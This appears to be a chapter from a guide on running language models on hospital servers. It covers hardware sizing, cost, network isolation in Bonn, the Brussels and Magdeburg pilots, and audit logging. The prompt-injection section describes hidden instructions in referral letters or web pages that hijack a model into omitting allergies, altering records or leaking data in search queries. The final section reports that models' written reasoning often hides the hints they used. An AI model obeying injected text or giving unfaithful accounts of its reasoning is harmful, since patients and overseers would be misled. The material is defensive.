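*Quantisation* stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A parameter takes 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The Bonn service ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on eight graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. At 8 bits the weights would have needed 671 GB, which is more than the cards hold. At 4 bits they need about 336 GB, which leaves roughly 300 GB for the users' text.

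*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes a server in Lausanne with three older graphics cards that held 72 GB in total. The largest model the team tested had 24 billion parameters, which need 48 GB at 16 bits. But the cards could not work with the 16-bit format the model's developers had used, so the software expanded every parameter to 32 bits, and the model then needed 96 GB. The software moved part of it into the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

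A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits needs about 35 GB of memory. The Lausanne team ruled out models of this size, even compressed, although one would have fit on their graphics cards. A 4-bit model of that size did well on the Finnish records. A hospital with old hardware should compare the memory a compressed model needs with the memory it has before concluding that it can run only small models.

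The formula gives a minimum because most "4-bit" files keep some parameters at higher precision. By the formula, a 27-billion-parameter model should take 13.5 GB at 4 bits, but the file used in *Capacity over TFLOPS* (Yune, Majeed and Balan, 2026) was 16.65 GB. Planning from the actual file size is safer.

### Memory for the patients' text

The machine also has to hold the text it is working on. For every token in a request, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the attention mechanism consults as it writes the answer. In each layer several *heads* do this in parallel. The memory for one token is:

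*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × width of each head × bytes per value*

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes per value, its key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A request of 8,000 tokens, enough for a long letter with instructions and an answer, therefore needs 2.6 GB of cache.

Each additional simultaneous user needs the same amount of memory. Ten people with 8,000 tokens each need 26 GB, which fits on one 80 GB card along with 35 GB of weights. Forty people need 105 GB, three times as much as the weights. A chart of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB for one doctor, and a million tokens, the advertised limit of Qwen4 and Ergo, would take 328 GB in a model with these dimensions. Some models, such as DeepSeek's, need less than the formula predicts because they store a compressed form of the keys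 and values.

The number of simultaneous requests is usually smaller than managers expect. The average is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the seconds each one takes, divided by 3,600. In the Bonn pilot, 22 radiologists sent 40 requests in the busiest hour, and the server never handled more than two at once. The hospital in Ohio writes 200 letters a day. If doctors spread them over eight hours and each takes 45 seconds, the average is about 0.3 simultaneous requests. Discharges cluster before lunch, so the hospital might plan for five simultaneous requests.

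Bonn's eight cards were there to hold the model, since serving two users would have taken little memory. Nowak and colleagues suggest that hospitals with similar hardware use newer, smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which can fit on a single card.

### How fast the model writes

To produce each token, the processor has to read all the active weights from memory. Memory *bandwidth*, the number of gigabytes the processor can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

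*maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights*

An ordinary desktop computer reads about 50 GB a second from its main memory. Generating each token requires reading the whole model, so with the 16.65 GB model that Yune and colleagues used, the computer could produce at most 3 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. A workstation graphics card reads close to 1,000 GB a second, so the same model could reach nearly 60. When reading the prompt, though, the processor can handle many tokens in one pass through the weights, so the wait before the first word depends more on how fast it calculates.

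Mixture-of-experts models have a higher maximum speed because the processor reads only the chosen experts for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses 8 of its 256 experts per token, plus one that all tokens share. At 4 bits per parameter, the processor reads about 2 GB per token, compared with 17.5 GB for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters. The hospital still needs enough memory for all the experts, since the next token may use different ones.

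Models that span several cards also have to pass intermediate results between them. In Bonn, DeepSeek-R1 produced about 25 tokens a second, a speed that Nowak and colleagues say was limited by slow links between the cards in an older server. The radiologists gave the model median ratings of 7 out of 10 for speed and 10 out of 10 for stability.

*Batching* makes a shared service much cheaper to run. Reading the model's weights is slow, but the processor can use each read to work out the next token for many users. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese summary of the launch post on the model site Hugging Face, gives figures for one Nvidia H200, a data-centre card. The card produced about 330 tokens a second for a single request and about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Each of the 64 users received about 42 tokens a second, which is faster than people read.

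At that rate the card could generate the Ohio hospital's 200 letters, at 1,000 tokens each, in about 75 seconds, and the hospital's machine would be idle for the rest of the day.

### Running a model on an ordinary computer

A hospital can also run a model without a graphics card. Yune and colleagues (October 2026) tested two ordinary computers, a desktop with 67 GB of memory and an older mobile workstation with 34 GB. Their graphics cards had only 6 GB and 4 GB of memory, far too little for a model with 27 billion parameters, so the team ran everything on the main processor. They used invented patient records and did not assess the quality of the answers.

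| | Desktop | Mobile workstation |
|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model: wait for the first word | 18 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 27-billion-parameter model: tokens per second | 2.36 | 0.62 |
| 2-billion-parameter model: wait for the first word | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2-billion-parameter model: tokens per second | 19.4 | 2.36 |

The larger model would need about seven minutes to write a 1,000-token letter on the desktop and 28 minutes on the mobile workstation, which is too slow for bedside use. Running overnight, the desktop could write about 100 letters in 12 hours, which is plenty for a small practice but half of what the Ohio hospital needs. Electricity would cost less than a cent a letter. Yune and colleagues estimated the power from the processor's rating instead of measuring it, but the cost would stay below a cent even if their estimate were several times too low.

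The smaller model is fast enough on the desktop to use while a patient waits. But the Lausanne team was dissatisfied with the letters that models with 8 billion or more parameters produced in 2025, so a model with 2 billion is a risky choice.

A mixture-of-experts model may be the best choice for such a computer, because desktop memory is cheap but has limited bandwidth. The formula gives Qwen4-35B-A3B a limit of about 25 tokens a second, roughly eight times that of the 27-billion-parameter model. Real speeds would be lower, and Yune and colleagues did not test a model of this type.

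Recent phones can run the compressed version of MedGemma 2's small medical model, which takes 4 to 5 GB. Google lists speeds of 17 to 22 tokens a second on these phones but has not published accuracy scores for that version, so a clinic would have to test it before relying on it.

### Emory's cost calculation

The Emory team that fine-tuned Gemma to label head-CT reports also worked out the cost. Mansuri and colleagues compared the price of one report on their own graphics card with the price of sending it to GPT-4o. In their method, the local cost of a report is:

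*(card price ÷ hours of use over its life + electricity per hour) ÷ reports per hour*

The estimate assumes that the card costs $8,000 and that the department uses it 4,000 hours a year for three years, or 12,000 hours, which comes to $0.67 an hour. The card draws 350 watts, which adds about $0.04 an hour at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. At 4,500 reports an hour, the card and electricity together cost about $0.00016 per report.

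A report sent to GPT-4o used 808 tokens of input, at $2.50 per million, and 42 tokens of output, at $10 per million. That came to $0.0024, about 15 times as much, or about 8 times as much with the 50% discount for overnight batch jobs.

Setting up the local model cost about $6. GPT-4o's labels for the 2,000 training reports cost $4.88, and the fine-tuning run, which took an hour and 39 minutes, cost $1.17. The break-even volume is the number of reports a year at which the savings pay for the set-up:

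*set-up cost ÷ 3 years ÷ (API price per report − local cost per report)*

This gives about 900 reports a year, or 1,900 against the batch price. When Mansuri and colleagues included the cost of all 20 of their experimental training runs, the figures rose to about 10,500 and 22,600.

### What happens when the card is idle

A hospital that labelled 900 reports a year would use the card for 12 minutes. Under Emory's method, those minutes would cost 14 cents, but the hospital would still have paid $8,000 for the card. The method is fair if other departments keep the server occupied for the rest of its 4,000 hours, but it greatly understates the cost for a hospital that buys a card for this one job.

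Counting the card's full price changes the result completely. Spread over three years, that price comes to $2,667 a year, whether or not anybody uses the card. The next table uses Emory's other figures.

| Reports a year | GPT-4o at the standard price | Own card, charged only for hours used | Own card, bought for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2 | $2 | $2,669 |
| 10,000 | $24 | $4 | $2,669 |
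| 100,000 | $244 | $18 | $2,670 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,440 | $160 | $2,678 |

The break-even volume rises from 900 reports a year to about 1.1 million, or 3,000 a day. Compared with the batch price, it is 2.2 million reports a year. Even at 1.1 million reports, the card would be in use for only 244 hours a year.

The result also depends on how fast the software runs, and Mansuri and colleagues estimated 4,500 reports an hour from published benchmarks without measuring it. In Bern, a card with the same amount of memory took about 44 seconds for each mammography report, or 82 an hour. At that speed, Emory's method gives a local cost of almost a cent per report, more than GPT-4o's price. The jobs differ, because the Bern software ran up to 79 separate questions through the model for each report, which would also have raised the API bill. But a hospital should time its own software before it relies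 on anyone's cost per report.

A local card pays off most clearly on very large one-off jobs. Labelling an archive of 10 million reports would cost about $12,200 even at GPT-4o's batch price. One $8,000 card, which the hospital would keep, could finish the job in about three months at Emory's estimated speed.

### Staff, spares and repeated testing

Mansuri and colleagues counted the cost of the graphics card but not the rest of the computer. Dennstädt and colleagues listed every part of their Bern workstation, even the keyboard and mouse. It cost about 7,600 Swiss francs ($8,300), including 6,000 francs for the graphics card. Neither they nor Emory included staff costs, and Emory's $6 for set-up also excludes the time of the radiologists who labelled 200 reports to check the model.

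For most hospitals, staff will cost more than everything else. Suppose the Ohio hospital buys two of these workstations, so that the service survives a breakdown, and gives a quarter of an engineer's time to running them. With an engineer who costs the hospital $160,000 a year, the yearly bill looks like this:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Two workstations, replaced after three years | $5,500 |
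| A quarter of an engineer | $40,000 |
| **Total for 73,000 letters** | **$45,500, or about 62 cents a letter** |

At GPT-4o's prices, a letter with 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 1.4 cents, or about $1,000 a year for all the letters. If the hosted model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the annual bill rises to about $4,700. Local hardware then looks competitive on cost, but not once the engineer's pay is included.

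Hosted models also bring testing costs. Providers retire old versions, sometimes within months, and the hospital should then test the replacement on its own letters. Testing 315 letters takes about 105 hours of clinicians' time, which at $100 an hour costs $10,500, more than a workstation. A hospital with a local model pays for this testing only when it chooses to upgrade, which Mansuri and colleagues count as an advantage. It must still upgrade eventually, because the gap to newer models widens every year.

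Hardware also ages. The cards in Lausanne were roughly ten years old by 2026 and couldn't handle the 16-bit format, so every model needed twice as much memory. A hospital that doesn't budget for replacing its hardware will probably end up with the same problem.

Cost is therefore a weak reason for most hospitals to run a model locally. But a local model costs 62 cents a letter, far less than a few minutes of a doctor's time, so a hospital that wants to keep its records on site can usually afford one.

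### Small clinics and shared services

A small clinic can't spread the cost this way. Suppose a practice writes 20 letters a day, or 5,000 a year. A hosted model would cost it about $70 a year at GPT-4o's prices. One workstation costs $2,800 a year, and a contractor who updates and checks it for two hours a month, at $100 an hour, adds $2,400. Running the model locally would therefore cost the clinic about a dollar a letter, and it would have no spare machine or weekend support.

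The clinic could have a desktop it already owns write the letters overnight. It would not need to buy a workstation, but someone would still have to maintain the software. A clinic without reliable IT support should use a hosted model for its routine letters, under a business associate agreement (BAA) and with zero data retention. Addiction and psychiatric clinics have a better reason to pay for a local model, but they need IT support just as much.

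Practices in a region could share one service, and a single GPU could easily handle the load. If 100 practices each sent 20 letters a day, an H200 would generate all 2,000 in under 15 minutes, and a workstation card with a fifth of its bandwidth would take about an hour. Two workstations and a full-time engineer would cost about $165,000 a year, or $1,650 per practice, compared with $5,200 for each practice that ran its own. With these assumptions, sharing becomes cheaper at about 32 practices. Each practice would also have access to a spare machine and an engineer who knows the system.

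A large hospital is the obvious choice to run such a service because it already has a data centre and security staff. The service in Bonn began with 22 radiologists and now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees, so one team can support many departments. Independent clinics are harder to support because each has its own record system and legal responsibility for its patients.

The clinics' letters would still leave their buildings. In the United States the hospital would become the clinics' business associate, and each clinic would need a BAA with it. In Europe the hospital would usually be their data processor, and a German clinic would have to check whether the service counts as a cloud service that needs a C5 attestation. The clinics would gain an operator that they know, can visit, and that has no reason to train a commercial model on their patients' letters. They should still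 ask it the same questions about logs, access and deletion as they would ask OpenAI or Amazon.

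## Building a service that patient data cannot leave

Patient data can still leak when a hospital runs a model on its own server. The server runs many programs besides the model, and any of them may have a flaw, an unsafe setting or hidden malicious code. When Nowak and colleagues designed the service at University Hospital Bonn, they assumed that an attacker would eventually control one of these programs, and they tried to prevent that program from sending data out. They have published the software, so another hospital can install the system and repeat their tests.

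### How a local server leaks

The simplest way for patient data to leak is through a server that strangers can reach. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. In *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but requires no login. If a researcher changes that setting so that a colleague can use the model from another room, and the hospital's firewall has a gap, anyone on the internet can use the model or install another one.

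On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 55%. Germany had the most servers, with 1,306. The signs were mostly leftover entries in the lists of installed models, so the scan does not show that anyone read private text. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, counted 36,769 AI services open to the internet, and only about 2% of them required a login. Neither count shows how many belonged to hospitals.

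A correctly configured server can still run flawed software. The Bonn service uses vLLM, a program that runs a model and answers requests to it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes a weakness in how vLLM handled images and video that let an attacker run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default installation has no login and that switching on an access key did not prevent the attack. The attack worked only on models that accept video, so a text-only model would have been safer for rewriting letters. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

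Two other vLLM flaws let a malicious model take over the server that loaded it. One, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), worked only when vLLM ran in a particular mode. The other involved the setting that forbids vLLM to run code that comes with a model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that vLLM ignored this setting for two families of models, so a hospital could have followed the usual advice about downloaded models and still been exposed.

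Open WebUI, the chat page that staff see in Bonn, had a similar fault. Users could run program code through it even after the administrator had disabled that feature, according to *CVE-2026-45672*, a notice from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr. Two other flaws let one user take over another's account, one through a doctored profile picture (NVD, *CVE-2026-54013*) and one through a file preview (NVD, *CVE-2026-70486*). Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Open WebUI* lists a flaw that let users read, change or delete each other's files. The developers have fixed all of these, but the last fix came in version 0.11.0, so a hospital that last updated in spring still has a vulnerable chat page.

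Finally, somebody can tamper with the software before the hospital downloads it. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications to models. In March 2026, attackers published two altered releases of it after obtaining a developer credential through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. According to a warning on Openwall (2026), the altered code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* found that the code also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster.

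Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two further serious LiteLLM flaws in October. Attackers are already looking for servers like these. The security company Wiz set up decoys and recorded attacks that included credential theft and attempts to run commands, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

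### The parts of the Bonn system

A radiologist in Bonn opens the service in a web browser. The rest of the service runs on one server in the hospital's data centre, in *containers*, which are packages that keep each program and its files separate from the others on the machine.

Her request first reaches an entry proxy, a program called Nginx that receives connections and passes them on. It accepts them only from the hospital's network, either on site or over the remote-access link. This avoids the weakness of the open Ollama servers, because outsiders cannot even load the login page. The restriction does little against an attacker who already controls a hospital computer.

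The proxy passes the request to Open WebUI, which handles logins and chats. Open WebUI is a likely place for a break-in because it is the most complex program that users interact with directly. The team therefore removed most of its container's privileges and made many of the container's folders read-only. They also keep the service's keys and passwords in memory, because an intruder could find them more easily on disk.

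Open WebUI sends the text to vLLM, which runs the model. Staff computers can't connect to vLLM directly, so an attacker would normally have to break into another part of the service before exploiting a flaw like the one with images. Prometheus collects performance figures, and Grafana charts them.

#### Three network zones

The team placed the containers in three zones and limited where each zone can connect.

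| Zone | What runs there | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The proxy | In from the hospital network, and onward to the chat page |
| Internal | Open WebUI and vLLM | Only within the service, with no route to outside networks |
| Exit (optional) | Small relays for particular hospital systems | One fixed internal address for each relay |

The programs that handle patients' text run in the internal zone. If the weights or a tampered component contained code to steal data, that code could still read the text, but it would have no route to send it to the attacker.

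#### Egress filtering on the host

As a second barrier behind the zones, firewall rules on the server's own operating system, the *host*, block all traffic leaving the containers except what is on a short list. The rules are on the host because malicious code in a container could switch off a firewall running in the same container.

On a server built like Bonn's, the malicious code in the altered LiteLLM releases could have collected passwords but could not have sent them out. But the computer that staff use to download and prepare software usually has internet access, so the same code could have stolen credentials there. That computer should hold no patient data and no passwords that also work on the clinical server.

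An attacker who broke out of a container and took control of the host could rewrite the rules. Hospitals should therefore also block the server's outgoing traffic on a separate network firewall, which the attacker would not control.

#### Fixed exceptions

The service needs some outward connections. Staff log in with their usual hospital accounts, so it has to query the hospital's staff directory. These queries pass through a relay that Nowak and colleagues call an "airlock". The relay can connect only to the directory's fixed address, and it checks the directory server's certificate so that an impostor cannot take the server's place. These restrictions are meant to stop an attacker from smuggling patient data out inside login traffic.

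Each exception is another route the hospital has to secure, and exceptions tend to accumulate in useful services as people ask for email alerts, a link to the record system or a drug database. The hospital should record the purpose and owner of every exception and remove those that nobody uses.

#### Automatic shutdown

The service also checks its own isolation while it runs. If a forbidden outward connection becomes possible, for instance because a technician has deleted a firewall rule, the software stops the containers even if no data has left. A firewall mistake can therefore take the service offline. This is a good trade for drafting letters, since doctors can still write them without it.

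The system passed all its automated tests, and the monitoring recorded no forbidden connection during the pilot. The tests are the better evidence, since a week without incident among 22 cooperative colleagues is weak evidence that the system would stop a determined attacker. But the tests only check routes that the team thought of, so a hospital should also hire outside testers, give them an ordinary staff account and see how far they get.

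#### Updates

An isolated server can't download its own fixes, so someone has to bring them in. Installing every release on the day it appears risks bringing in a tampered one, but waiting for months leaves known flaws unfixed. A hospital could reasonably install security fixes within days, after checking the advisory and the file's hash, and leave routine releases for a few weeks, by which time others may have noticed any tampering. Isolation makes a short delay safer for flaws that attackers need an outside connection to exploit, but not for flaws that let one member of staff read another's files.

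### Getting approval

The Bonn team worked on the approvals while it built the system, and it built the officers' demands into the design.

| Who had to agree | What they provided or demanded |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding, and the formal basis for running the service on clinical systems |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of the architecture, data flows and safeguards; a limit of 30 days on stored chats |
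| Information security officer | A live audit, and a separate document on the software, access controls and security measures |
| Works council | Voluntary use, and no usage statistics for monitoring employees |
| Compliance department | Human oversight, notices that text is AI-generated, and a training course before anyone gets access |

The compliance department treated the hospital as a "deployer", a user of an AI system under the EU's AI Act, so training became a condition of access. The team made the chat page enforce this. Employees who pass the course join a group in the staff directory, and Open WebUI refuses anyone outside it. Other hospitals could copy this, because an auditor can quickly test a login rule, whereas a rule in a staff handbook depends on people having read it.

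A service's stated purpose also affects the approvals it needs. Bonn defined its service as a tool that helps with radiology text and makes no autonomous clinical decisions. University hospital Saint-Luc in Brussels built a similar service that also helps with diagnosis, and notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was a medical device developed in-house. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, put it in class IIa, a medium-risk category. A hospital that plans to add diagnostic features later should find out early whether those features would change the legal status of the whole tool.

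### A week with 22 radiologists

The Bonn pilot ran for one week in July 2025. Its 22 participants included 17 residents, who were still in specialist training. They could use ten ready-made prompts whenever they liked and afterwards rated each one they had tried. They also reported *critical errors*, meaning invented, missing or wrong content that could have harmed a patient if uncorrected.

| Task | Users who reported on errors | Median quality (0–10) | Median minutes saved | Users who saw a critical error |
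|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Guideline recommendations | 10 | 8.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for the patient | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Follow-up report | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Restructuring a CT report | 5 | 8 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Diagnosis codes for billing | 9 | 8 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Correcting and improving a report's content | 18 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
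| Emails | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Drafting the conclusion of a report | 16 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Translation was rated highest, but by only two people. The result for correcting grammar is more reliable because it comes from 13 users. Drafting a conclusion had the lowest quality score and the most reports of critical errors, including two users who saw several. This pattern is plausible because the model has to decide which findings matter when it writes a conclusion, but only has to preserve the existing content when it corrects grammar.

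The discharge letter for the heart-failure patient most resembles simplifying a report, for which none of the seven users saw a critical error. With so few users, the true share of radiologists who would see one could still be about a third. The survey counted users who saw errors rather than answers that contained them, so it can't give an error rate per letter. It also missed any errors the radiologists did not notice, which are the ones most likely to reach a patient. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent panel to check the answers.

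The median wait for the first output was 3.13 seconds. The wait for a usable answer was longer because DeepSeek-R1 generates its reasoning first. At the pilot's 25 tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer would take about 40 seconds. The pilot ran at most two requests at once, so it did not test how the server handles many requests at once.

The radiologists saw great potential for coding diagnoses but said that checking the suggested codes saved little over looking them up. All these ratings apply only to the pilot's users and its 2025 model.

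### A model inside the record system in Brussels

The Brussels hospital put its model, Qwen3-235B, inside Epic, the record system its doctors already use. A physician can open the chat page from a patient's chart and ask about that patient. The software adds the patient's allergies, drugs and conditions to the prompt, along with up to 20 clinical documents within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also fetch up to ten recent documents from a regional network that connects Brussels care providers.

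Epic controls what the service can see by issuing a temporary access token that covers only the current patient and the data this user may open. A nurse who asks the model about a chart she is not allowed to read should therefore get nothing. In Bonn's pilot, the radiologists used a separate chat page. The Brussels design avoids copying and pasting and applies the record system's own permissions to the model, but it also gives the service a live connection to the records.

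In the one-month pilot, 18 of the 28 physicians used the tool daily and five stopped using it after trying it. Afterwards the hospital opened it to physicians, nurses and students. From 8 May to 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations. More than a third of these were searches for a specific fact, about a quarter were summaries, and 11% concerned clinical decisions.

The totals show that staff were willing to use a local model built into their normal software. Staff averaged between 14 and 15 conversations each over five months, so many people used it lightly. Griot and colleagues found that 561 users came back at least weekly. They chose not to measure time savings or effects on patients, which would have needed a controlled study.

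Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. People who rate answers are not typical users, so the hospital can't use those figures to estimate how often the model is wrong. Individual ratings can also mislead. In the pilot, one positive rating came with a comment that the model had misreported the details of an eye operation. The most common complaint was missing information. One physician noticed that the tool had no pathology results, which the hospital's data interface had not indexed properly. A doctor who did not notice could have assumed the results were normal.

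Griot and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for ratings. That is the better method, and a hospital should budget for clinicians to do it.

### Magdeburg's survey

University Medicine Magdeburg took a cheaper route, running Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a single graphics card. Its team estimated the cost per word at about ten times that of a hosted model. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users two months after the launch in March 2025. Of 322 registered users, 91 gave complete answers, and 40 of those (44%) reported saving at least half an hour a week.

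The other 231 users did not give complete answers. If none of them saved half an hour, the share of registered users who did is 12%, and if all of them did, it is 84%. The low end seems more likely, because enthusiasts tend to answer surveys about tools they like. However, the three units that returned the most questionnaires were offered free data storage, which may have drawn in less enthusiastic users. Only 27 of the 91 people who gave complete answers worked in health care, and the largest group was administrative staff.

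People are also poor at estimating how much time they save, because they remember the letters that came out well and forget the time they spent on those that did not. A record system's time stamps would be more reliable, particularly if the hospital introduced the tool in some departments before others and compared them. Grünig and colleagues warn readers to treat the savings with caution. Twelve respondents complained of false answers, such as references the model had invented.

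Together, the three hospitals give good evidence that a local service can run and that staff will use it. None has shown that its service improves care or saves time overall.

### When the model reads outside documents or uses tools

An instruction hidden in a referral letter is most dangerous when the model can call tools, such as a search engine or the record system. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and can't always tell them apart.

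Nowak and colleagues argue that a local agent working only with internal clinical databases handles trusted data, which lowers this risk. That is true of laboratory values but less true of a patient's full record, which contains letters from other clinics, scanned forms and messages from patients. The Brussels service reads PDFs from other providers, and anyone who can get a document into that network can add text to the model's input.

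Blocking outgoing connections still limits the damage, as the Bonn team says, because a hijacked model could not send the chart to a stranger. But the model could leave a drug allergy out of a summary or, if it had permission to write to the record, change an entry. It could also misuse a permitted connection. The Brussels service searches the hospital's procedures, which are stored on Microsoft's cloud, through a gateway that carries only non-patient documents. Griot and colleagues state that no patient data leave the hospital this way. A hospital that copies this setup should check the search queries as well as the documents, because a model reading a chart could put a patient's name or rare diagnosis into a query.

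Agent software can introduce new security holes. NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper for an AI agent, has fixed limits on outgoing traffic that Nowak and colleagues liken to their own. In August, The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reported that one way of installing NemoClaw on Windows left the local model accessible without a login. A malicious web page could have used a visitor's browser to reach the model and plant lasting instructions in it. Blocking connections from the internet would not have stopped this, because the browser was already inside the network.

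A hospital can reduce these risks by giving the model as little power as the task allows. It should let the model read but not write, limit it to one patient at a time, as Epic's token does, and have a clinician approve anything that changes a record. The Brussels team also keeps a local copy of selected medical literature, so the model can search it without connecting to the internet. Nobody should browse the web on the machine that runs the model.

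### A checklist for testing isolation

The tests below include those that Bonn automated and others based on the published flaws. They can show that particular routes are closed, but no set of tests can rule out routes that nobody thought of. The hospital should run them on a copy of the service with invented patients, and repeat them after every update. Before testing that a connection is blocked, staff should, as a control, try the same connection from a computer that is allowed out, because a faulty test would also fail to connect.

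| Test | The service passes if |
|---|---|
| From inside every container, try to reach public addresses by web request and ping, over both IPv4 and IPv6 | Every attempt fails |
| From inside every container, look up a made-up internet name (stolen text can travel inside the name) | The lookup never leaves the hospital |
| From each exit relay, try a different address and a different port from the permitted ones | Only the listed address and port respond |
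| Scan the hospital's public addresses from outside, then try to open the service from the guest Wi-Fi | The service does not respond in either case |
| From an ordinary staff computer, contact vLLM directly, going round the chat page | The connection fails |
| Delete a firewall rule on purpose | The containers stop, and someone receives an alert |
| Call every disabled feature directly, without using the menus | The service refuses, whatever the settings page shows |
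| With one staff account, try to open another user's chats and files, and the chart of a patient that account may not see | The service refuses |
| Put a harmless hidden instruction in an invented referral letter and ask for a summary | The model uses no tool that the user did not ask for, and the summary is complete |
| Process a letter about an invented patient with a unique name, then search the firewall logs, gateway queries and backups for that name | The name appears only where the hospital's plan says it should |
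| Compare the installed versions and file hashes with the approved list and with current security advisories | Everything matches, and no known serious flaw remains open |

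## Keeping audit records and governing the data over time

Months after a hospital starts using a model, a patient, a regulator or the hospital's lawyers may ask who saw the patient's data, which model and prompt produced a particular answer, or why the model gave that answer. Good logs show who saw the data and usually which model ran. Nobody can yet fully explain why a model gave an answer, even when it runs on the hospital's own server.

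### Who saw the record

A hospital that can't show who opened a record can be at fault even if nobody proves misuse. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her file at the hospital where she both worked and received treatment. The system listed only the five most recent consultations, showed the department but not the person, and erased these entries when the file went back to the archive. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her private life.

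A hospital's own software can record which employee sent which letter, whether the model is hosted or runs on the hospital's servers. With a hosted model, the hospital depends on the provider to record which of the provider's staff opened any retained text, and few customers can see those records. Under zero data retention, the provider's staff have nothing to open later, but the hospital's own log is the only detailed record of the request.

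A hospital that runs its own model can log everything, including when an administrator opens the chat database directly. But an administrator with full control of the server could edit the log. HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) warns that unprotected logs let intruders and dishonest staff hide what they did. The hospital can reduce this risk by immediately copying each entry to a separate machine that the same administrators do not control.

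In Brussels, the model reads charts through the record system's own permissions, so the record system's audit log covers those reads. The privacy officer can check the model's use of a chart in the same log as everyone else's.

### Which model and prompt produced the answer

Many hosted models have a short name that always points to the newest version. If a hospital's software uses that name, the model can change without anyone at the hospital noticing. Programmers should request a dated version instead and log the version name returned with each answer.

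A dated model version only helps until the provider retires it, and the provider can still change the filters and software around it before then. OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint", a code for the set-up behind an answer, partly to help customers notice such changes. In experiments that Sugihara and colleagues review, the same input produced different answers under one fingerprint and the same answer under different fingerprints. Those experiments are several model generations old, but they are a good reason not to treat a fingerprint as proof of which system ran.

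For a local model, the hash of the weights file identifies the weights exactly. The hospital should also log the version of the software that runs them, because a security update can change the answers while the weights stay the same. After each update, staff can run a fixed set of about 50 test letters through the model and review any whose output has changed.

The hospital should keep old model files too. A compressed copy of gpt-oss-120b takes 59 GB, which costs very little to store. Without the file, a hash only identifies a model that nobody can run any more.

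Prompts change more frequently than models, often because someone informally improves the wording. Each version of a prompt needs a number and a date, and staff should not be able to overwrite an old one.

### Why the same letter can produce two answers

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours them. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Fixing the *seed*, the starting number for the random choices, makes those choices repeat.

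Answers can still differ at a temperature of zero because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A graphics card processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

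In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to a version of Qwen3-235B, the model the Brussels hospital uses, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers changed the calculations so that the batch no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

Sugihara and colleagues report that small local models come close to giving the same answer each time a request is repeated under controlled conditions. A busy hospital service doesn't have those conditions. An investigator can rerun an old request alone, but can't recreate the other requests that the GPU was processing at the time, which may have affected the answer. The hospital should therefore store each answer, because it may not be able to reproduce it.

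### Why the model wrote what it did

A researcher who has a model's weights can follow every multiplication behind an answer. But even a small model has billions of parameters, and none of them corresponds to a rule like "tell heart-failure patients to weigh themselves". Asking the model to explain its answer produces more text, which may not match the calculation.

The reasoning that some models write before answering is not a reliable explanation either. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the model in Bonn's pilot, did so 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. An investigator can still use stored reasoning as a lead, but should not report it as the explanation for an error.

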